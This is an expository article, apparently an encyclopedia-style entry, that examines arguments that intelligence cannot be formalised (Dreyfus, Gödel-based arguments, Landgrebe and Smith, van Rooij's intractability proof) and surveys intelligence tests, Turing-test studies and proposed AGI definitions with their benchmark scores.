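Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. The one he called non-formal included solving riddles, translating between natural languages and recognising varied and distorted patterns. He wrote "None" for the kind of program that could do these things. He concluded that progress there must wait for a completely different sort of computer, whose "only existing prototype is the little-understood human brain". This is close to the waiting argument that Allen and Greaves made 46 years later.

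Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, returned to the subject in 1988 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. By then, AI researchers had spent years on small artificial settings called microworlds. The best known was a simulated set of blocks that a program called SHRDLU moved and described in response to English commands. The researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and join them together until they covered everyday life. The brothers thought this could not work, because everyday activities make sense only against a shared background of purposes, tools and social roles. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, they held that this background consists mostly of skills. A child who has played with water and sand for years may simply have learned how typical liquids and solids behave and how to respond to them. If so, there is no theory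 underlying common-sense physics to write down.

### Writing the rules down anyway

Rules worked well in some narrow fields. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built one called MYCIN, which used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A typical rule used a bacterium's shape, its reaction to a stain and some fact about the patient to identify the species with a stated degree of confidence.

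*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) compares MYCIN's prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis with those of five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts judged every prescription without knowing which ones came from a computer, because an earlier, unblinded study had left room for bias. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. Even MYCIN's prescriptions, the highest rated, failed to satisfy the experts about a third of the time, partly because the experts disagreed about the right treatment.

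MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. Its builders stopped developing it in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its rules badly out of date. It also depended on people for the kind of skill that interested Polanyi, because someone had to look down the microscope, recognise what was there and type it in.

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, to write down common sense. His staff entered statements in a logical language, such as "every tree is a plant" and "plants eventually die", and the program could combine these to infer that trees eventually die. Because a statement can be true in one context and false in another (Dracula is a vampire in fiction, but there are no vampires in reality), the staff divided the statements among thousands of contexts called microtheories.

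Writing down common sense was a far larger job than people had expected. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that Minsky once hoped it would take only a catalogue of a few hundred thousand facts. Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million assertions, most of them entered by hand, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. An assertion can be much smaller than a rule, so the two totals are not strictly comparable, but the project had taken about three times the estimated work and was still unfinished. Turing had been more realistic. He calculated in 1950 that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and wrote that a faster method seemed desirable.

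Lenat had wanted Cyc to eventually learn the rest by reading. It never did, though some organisations paid to use it for particular jobs, such as searching medical records. In his last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2023, Lenat proposed combining a system like Cyc with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Those models could already answer a wide range of everyday questions without anyone having typed in common sense as rules. Almost forty years of well-organised work on Cyc was not enough, though that doesn't prove that writing the rules down is impossible.

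### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills are so well developed that people use them without effort and with little awareness of how they work. If he is right, the abilities people find easiest are often the hardest for them to explain to a programmer.

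The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict which problems AI will find hard. He thinks it mainly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the tasks that remain are those that are easy for one and hard for the other, which looks like a paradox.

Driving is a good test because it depends on sight, movement and judgements about other people that few drivers could put into words. The company Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. According to its own analyses, these cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

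Driverless cars have had more trouble with unusual scenes, such as construction zones and roads where police officers are directing traffic. These scenes resemble Turing's example of the broken traffic light. Most drivers have never learned a rule about a row of patrol cars moving slowly across every lane, but they can guess what the officers want.

Robots that handle objects have operated less in public than driverless cars. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot controlled by its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though it still made mistakes. The company's engineers trained the model on examples instead of writing rules for handling each kind of object.

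Moravec was largely right about the order of events. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and driverless taxis did not become common in any city until the 2020s. But even skills with a very long evolutionary history, though hard to program, were not out of reach.

### Why a machine can have a skill that nobody can state

Even if Dreyfus was right that nobody will ever write down the rules of common sense, that would not prove that machines can't have it. Having skilled people write down rules is only one way to give a machine their skill.

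Sometimes an outsider knows a rule that the skilled person does not. Cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but Polanyi could give the formula, and engineers have built bicycles that steer themselves to stay upright. In Turing's terms, balancing a bicycle follows a law of behaviour even though riders have no rule of conduct for it.

A machine can also reach the same result by another method. Dreyfus had good reason to think that a chess player's sense of danger is hard to define. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gave it a rough definition and had it examine about 200 million positions a second. Looking that far ahead made up for much of what the definition missed.

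The most general alternative is teaching by example, which Polanyi describes in his own account of education. Medical students and geology students learn to recognise diseases and rocks in practical classes, by looking at specimens until they can see the likeness. Their teachers cannot tell them exactly what to look for, and the students cannot say afterwards what they have learned. The ability is passed on without being specified, so Premise 1 is false as a general claim about how abilities are acquired. Its defenders need to explain why machines should be different.

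Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks in the 1950s, thought that they were not. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote him, most researchers asked what logical structure a system needs in order to have some property. He asked "what kind of a system can evolve property X", and thought he could answer this in some cases without answering the other question. ("Learning from examples instead of writing a specification" explains how such systems work.)

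Dreyfus and Dreyfus admired Rosenblatt, but they were not sure that his approach would succeed either. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network might learn one that no person would consider reasonable. To share people's sense of what counts as similar, they suggested, a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and emotions, and even a body that can be injured. This objection is more serious than the missing rules because it applies to learning as well as to programming. But the evidence since then is mostly against it. Large language models have no bodies, yet they usually interpret a question as its writer intended. Ordinary digital computers now translate languages and recognise distorted patterns, two tasks for which Dreyfus could not name any kind of program in 1965.

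## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be formalised at all

Dreyfus argued mostly from what the programs of his day could not do, so later programs could prove him wrong. Other critics have looked for an argument that covers every possible program. If one of them is right, the waiting argument is too optimistic, because no amount of brain science would give engineers a description that a computer could follow.

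No computer can do certain tasks, even though they are exactly defined. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody wrote a program H that always decided this correctly. H could then be used to build a program D, which takes the text of any program as input and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H's output is "stops", D runs for ever, and if it is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. To turn this into an argument about minds, a critic has to show that people can do something that no program can.

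### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

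The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas built an argument on this in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961):

1. If a mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetic that the mind can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its sentence G.
3. The mind can see that G is true.
4. So F does not match the mind after all. The same goes for every other formal system, so the mind is not a machine.

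The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected a future theory of quantum gravity to explain it. On his view, building AGI would require new physics as well as advances in neuroscience.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore requires people to know that the system behind all their mathematical reasoning is free of contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960. History gives little reason to be confident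 about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are slips, which they correct when they notice them. But programmers can also write a program that withdraws a conclusion when it leads to a contradiction. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that we cannot expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

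The argument supports only a very narrow forecast, that a machine with fixed, consistent axioms will never prove one particular sentence. Nobody has shown that a person can prove the corresponding sentence for a system that matches the person's own reasoning. Penrose went further and held that computers would lack the understanding that mathematicians rely on. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs do not contradict Gödel's theorem, but they show that it does not prevent machines from contributing to mathematical research.

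*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) illustrates the argument with Kruskal's tree theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem states that in any endless sequence of finite trees (branching diagrams without loops), some tree fits inside a later one. Kirkpatrick holds that mathematicians can prove this in set theory but computers cannot, because computers' logic is second-order arithmetic, which is too weak for the proof.

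This is wrong in two ways. First, the logician Harvey Friedman showed that a fragment of second-order arithmetic is too weak to prove the theorem, but the full system can prove it. Second, computers are not limited to either system, since a programmer can give a computer the axioms of set theory as easily as any others. Kirkpatrick accepts that a computer can check a proof in set theory. A program could therefore generate every string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it reached a proof of Kruskal's theorem. This would be hopelessly slow, but it would not rely on copying or luck, the two methods that Kirkpatrick rules out.

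Kirkpatrick also suggests that people decide more reliably than software whether a program will halt. People often do well with ordinary bugs. But a program of only a few lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and for more than 350 years no mathematician could prove that it would never halt.

### A brain too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical. Their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that AGI is impossible for a different reason, which is that nobody can ever obtain the mathematical model it would need. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a computer scientist at Smith's own university, sets out the reasoning in steps. In shortened form they are:

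1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context, keeps evolving and has no fixed set of possible states. The second step of their argument resembles premise 3 of the waiting argument, but they think the wait would never end.

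In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base their argument mainly on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

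Landgrebe and Smith apply this argument to machine learning. Training lowers a program's average error on a sample of past cases. Statistical theory guarantees similar results on new cases only if they come from the same unchanging distribution, or pattern of probabilities. They hold that human behaviour and its surroundings never stay the same, and that the guarantee therefore never applies.

However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove failure. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet its odds never change and a few lines of code can simulate it. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith grant that real complex systems are not like this simple example, but they still need a further reason why brains are beyond mathematics.

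Rapaport found no such reason in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguished two meanings of "cannot". Nobody now knows how to model a brain completely, but that is much weaker than a proof that nobody ever could. The halting problem has a proof of the second kind, which assumes that a program could solve the problem and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite that proof as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no similar proof for their own claim. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replied that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

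He also objected to how much they demand of an AGI. The book states that for a machine meant to replace people in complex natural settings, "inexact predictions are insufficient", and that driverless cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. No human driver is that reliable. People misjudge emergencies and miss puns, and an AGI only has to come within the range of human ability. It also does not have to work as a brain does. Rapaport distinguishes between simulating an ability, which means producing the same results by any method, and emulating it by going through the same steps. The second step of the argument requires emulation, but many AI researchers want only the results.

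Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. A brain cannot contain a perfect model of the world, so adequate responses do not require one. In their 2026 paper, they do not address Rapaport's objections. They mainly answer the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because physics is computable and the brain is physical. They reply that this would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a reasonable objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but few AI developers plan to do that.

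The book did make a testable prediction, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport noted in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he denied that it understood what it was writing. The 2026 paper predicts instead that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", a token being a word or part of a word. Taken literally, this is false, because almost every long question is a new sequence. Landgrebe and Smith may mean unfamiliar kinds of problem, but new proofs of long-open theorems count against that too, since there was no finished proof for a model to copy.

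Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because they had seen them in training. Prior exposure makes scores too high, although some of the flawed problems lowered scores by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith agree that a bad test does not show that the ability is missing.

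### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, a computer scientist and two biologists, argued in "How Organisms Come to Know the World" that no algorithm can have general intelligence. Their argument begins with affordances, the opportunities for action that a thing offers to a particular organism. A screwdriver can drive a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its possible uses have no fixed number, because they depend on who has it, what that person wants and what else is nearby. One use also does not follow logically from another, so nobody can list them all in advance or write a rule that generates them. Organisms keep finding new uses for things, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argued that a program can only work within possibilities that its programmer has already defined.

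But a system that learns does not have to be given the list. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes the related point that a finite rulebook that can answer any question in arithmetic must contain a method that works for questions nobody wrote down, because a finite table cannot hold answers to infinitely many questions. Even a table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries.

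Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, whom Choi was not answering, could object that the uses of a screwdriver, unlike arithmetic, follow no rule. But people find new uses with finite brains that contain no complete list either, so the fact that nobody can list the uses does not show a difference between brains and machines. To show such a difference, Roli and his colleagues would have to establish independently that the brain does not find new uses by an algorithm.

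A programmer fixes a language model's possible outputs by fixing its vocabulary, but those outputs include a description of every use that anyone can describe in English, because any such description is a sequence of English words. The difficulty is picking a good sequence from an enormous number, just as the difficulty with NAND gates is picking the right circuit.

Psychologists test something close to this ability by asking people for unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The models had probably read many lists of such uses, and suggesting a use is easier than discovering one by handling the object. Still, the argument gives no reason to expect machines to do well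 at any part of the task.

Kirkpatrick raises a broader doubt, arguing that mathematicians deliberately made computability theory narrower than cognition. The history supports this, since Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a person calculating with pen and paper. But an invention can have uses beyond its original purpose. For example, meteorologists now forecast the weather on computers, although Turing's analysis had nothing to do with weather.

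Kirkpatrick's examples of AI failure do not help identify the missing ingredient either. In one of them, ChatGPT got about 45% of three-digit multiplications wrong in a test. Multiplication is computable, so that failure cannot be evidence of something beyond computation.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) are more cautious in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can work out anything that a step-by-step procedure can. They suggest that cognitive scientists have tacitly assumed that this limit on computation also applies to the mind, and they want researchers to examine whether some cognition is not algorithmic. They also warn against confusing a description with the thing it describes. For example, an engineer can calculate what a Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine, will do, but the governor itself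 does not calculate anything.

That distinction matters less to someone who only wants a machine that produces the same results than it does for theories of what a mind is. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also point out that nobody has proved that any process in nature is beyond computation. The existing proofs concern mathematical models that involve some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in the physical world.

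### Learning human behaviour from data

The last argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a program could therefore reproduce it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. She can use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The resulting program has to fit within a memory limit, and it only has to do slightly better than random guessing at choosing behaviours a person might show. The question is whether the problem is tractable, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the situation's description, such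 as its square or cube.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts believe have none. The rest of the proof goes like this:

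1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Run it on the puzzle, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the programs it produces on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, the first case is true, and otherwise the second is.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if the experts are right, Dr Ingenia has no such method.

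Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's labels can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, so a method could learn human behaviour and still fail the puzzle. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are too hard to learn. Shannon's theorem about circuits has the same limitation, since most functions need enormous circuits but reading a handwritten 3 does not.

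Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Every step works as well as it did before, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Learning methods succeed on such tasks because their inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, suit the data. Human behaviour also has plenty of structure that a method could use. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

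Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions can only make Dr Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's. Perfect data does make it easier, but the job also requires coping with any possible pattern, which makes it harder. The target also differs from AGI, because a machine that does the tasks people can do need not make the same choices they do, and its builders can train it on correct answers instead of typical ones.

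Van Rooij and colleagues predict from their proof that rigorous tests will always show AI systems to be unlike people. They say anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", which makes the prediction hard to refute. Their own standard of success is much lower, since a program only has to do slightly better than chance. Large language models predict one human behaviour, the next word of people's writing, far better than chance. The theorem is about how the work grows as situations get longer, so no single success can contradict it. But this also means it cannot show that situations of the length people actually face are out of reach, or set a date before which AGI is impossible.

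Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behaviour, and considers how someone might repair the proof. One idea is to point to human behaviour that is unpredictable by design, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No program could learn to predict the result without the key, but neither could another person. A more general repair would have to show that human behaviour as a whole is among the hard patterns, which would first require an exact mathematical definition of "human-like".

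## Defining intelligence by tests and lists of abilities

Psychologists have been measuring intelligence for more than a century without an exact definition of it. They give many people the same problems and compare the scores. If a good enough test can serve as a specification, premise 3 is doubtful, because someone can write and mark a test without knowing anything about neurons.

### The general factor and the first intelligence tests

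In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in several subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart. He used correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no such relationship. Every pair of measures had a positive correlation, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and telling notes apart, which means that children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others.

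Spearman proposed that each score depends partly on a general factor, g, that all the tests share, and partly on something specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its "loading". If he was right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. The positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. Three tests are too few to check the theory, because some set of loadings will usually fit them, but a fourth test makes a check possible. If a memory test correlates with vocabulary at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.48 and with puzzles at 0.42. Spearman's results roughly followed this pattern.

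The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores do not require a single general ability. They can also appear if the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random selection of them, so the correlations alone do not show what produces them.

The correlations also reflect only differences between people. Nearly every adult can recognise a cup or follow a simple story, so such tasks hardly affect them. Many of the abilities that AI researchers found hardest to program are ones that nearly all adults share, so g is a poor guide to what a machine needs.

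In France, Alfred Binet had a more practical aim, which was to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. In 1905 he and Théodore Simon published 30 tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words. They later grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a "mental age". Other psychologists divided this by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125.

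By 1923 intelligence tests were popular, and people were arguing about what they measured. The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a starting point for research, to be improved as psychologists learned more. It fails as a complete definition because a machine that stored the answer sheet would count as intelligent.

Later psychologists looked for structure below g. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) from acquired knowledge, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results. Kevin McGrew combined their work into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory as three levels, with g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.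 The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing, reaction time and smell. Psychologists still disagree about how much the broad abilities add to g, but most major intelligence tests now follow some version of this scheme.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to be worth discussing. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers now usually run, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

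In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program on a split screen, then chose the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time. Without that persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so most of them were not just guessing. In a further 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, they chose GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time.

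Jones and Bergen count a win rate of about 50% as a pass, a stricter standard than Turing's prediction. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without a persona were right 64% of the time, below the 70% maximum Turing predicted.

It is less clear what these victories measure. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it did not know something were unusually likely to be right. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. Turing had expected some of this. In his sample exchange, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

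In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) collected 72,191 Turing-like tests of language and vision with 1,916 human judges. How well a system passed for human had almost no correlation with its scores on ordinary measures of AI performance.

The result also depends on the judge. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had people and GPT-5 explain short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges then saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same story. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.27 when picking out the human answer and 0.77 when picking out the machine's. GPT-5, as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and punctuation identified the source 92.5% of the time. The answers therefore contained clear clues to their source,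 but most people did not use them well.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has far less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. But of 36 judges who questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and a person, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. With only 36 games, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Speech has been harder to imitate than text. None of the speech systems covered in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed, and the worst seemed human in only 7% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English.

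One advantage of Turing's game as a specification is that it leaves the machine's inner workings entirely open. But it relies on a judge whose standards change with experience, and it gives a builder no description of intelligence.

### Seventy definitions

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some stress learning, such as Walter Dearborn's "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, which a machine might do without learning anything. Pei Wang required a system to adapt when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, so a program that relies on unlimited time would not qualify.

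Legg and Hutter found three recurring ideas: an intelligent agent (anything that acts) interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't specify which goals and environments count or how much weight each should have. They later turned it into a formula (see "Mathematical definitions of intelligence").

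### Lists made for AI

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. According to *AGI Defined*, the team rated the large models of the time as "emerging AGI", one level above no AI. But the team did not supply tests that others could use to check these ratings.

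In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The team, which included McGrew, took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and scored each out of ten, so a total of 100 would count as AGI. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure only mental abilities.

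| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | updating a list in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retelling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
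| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no later model. The research group Epoch AI publishes an overall capability index on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. The higher score indicates continued progress, but a single index cannot show whether the zero for memory storage has changed.

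In March 2026, DeepMind researchers published a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

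Their test procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. The questions should be private, so that the system cannot have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms.

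Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with imaginary systems and give no scores for real ones. They say that good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to help build the tests in a public competition.

The two lists of ten abilities do not match. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a separate ability, but Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the points, while the DeepMind list has no separate heading for it. The DeepMind list does have a heading for social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread among knowledge, vision and reasoning.

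The lists count partly against premise 3. Burnell and colleagues drew on neuroscience, including brain imaging and patient studies, to choose which faculties to include. But the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory came mainly from test scores, and both lists describe what a system should be able to do, whatever mechanism it uses. Neither list is exact, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. It is a problem for premise 1 that OpenAI did not need either list to make progress. It had released GPT-4 and GPT-5 before Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition.

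### A brilliant machine with no memory

A system could prove theorems that no mathematician could prove, and read, write and reason better than nearly everyone, but keep nothing once a conversation ends. It might well pass a 15-minute Turing test, which doesn't require memory of earlier conversations. It could also count as competent or better in *Levels of AGI*, which requires a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks, not all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90 points, so it would not count as AGI under their definition. Its superhuman mathematics would score ten points, the same as GPT-5's. Burnell and colleagues would report a serious weakness that is likely to cause trouble in some real settings, rather than adding up the scores.

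Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total of 90 could hide this kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the more general criticism that adding the scores treats strength in one ability as if it could make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalizes a very low score much more heavily. A system with nine scores of 100% and one of 1% has an ordinary average of about 90% but a geometric mean of 63%, and if the last score is zero, so is the geometric mean. The choice between the two formulas can't be settled by any fact about intelligence, because how much a weakness matters depends on the task. Forgetting is a serious problem for an assistant on a year-long project but matters little when a program proves one theorem at a time.

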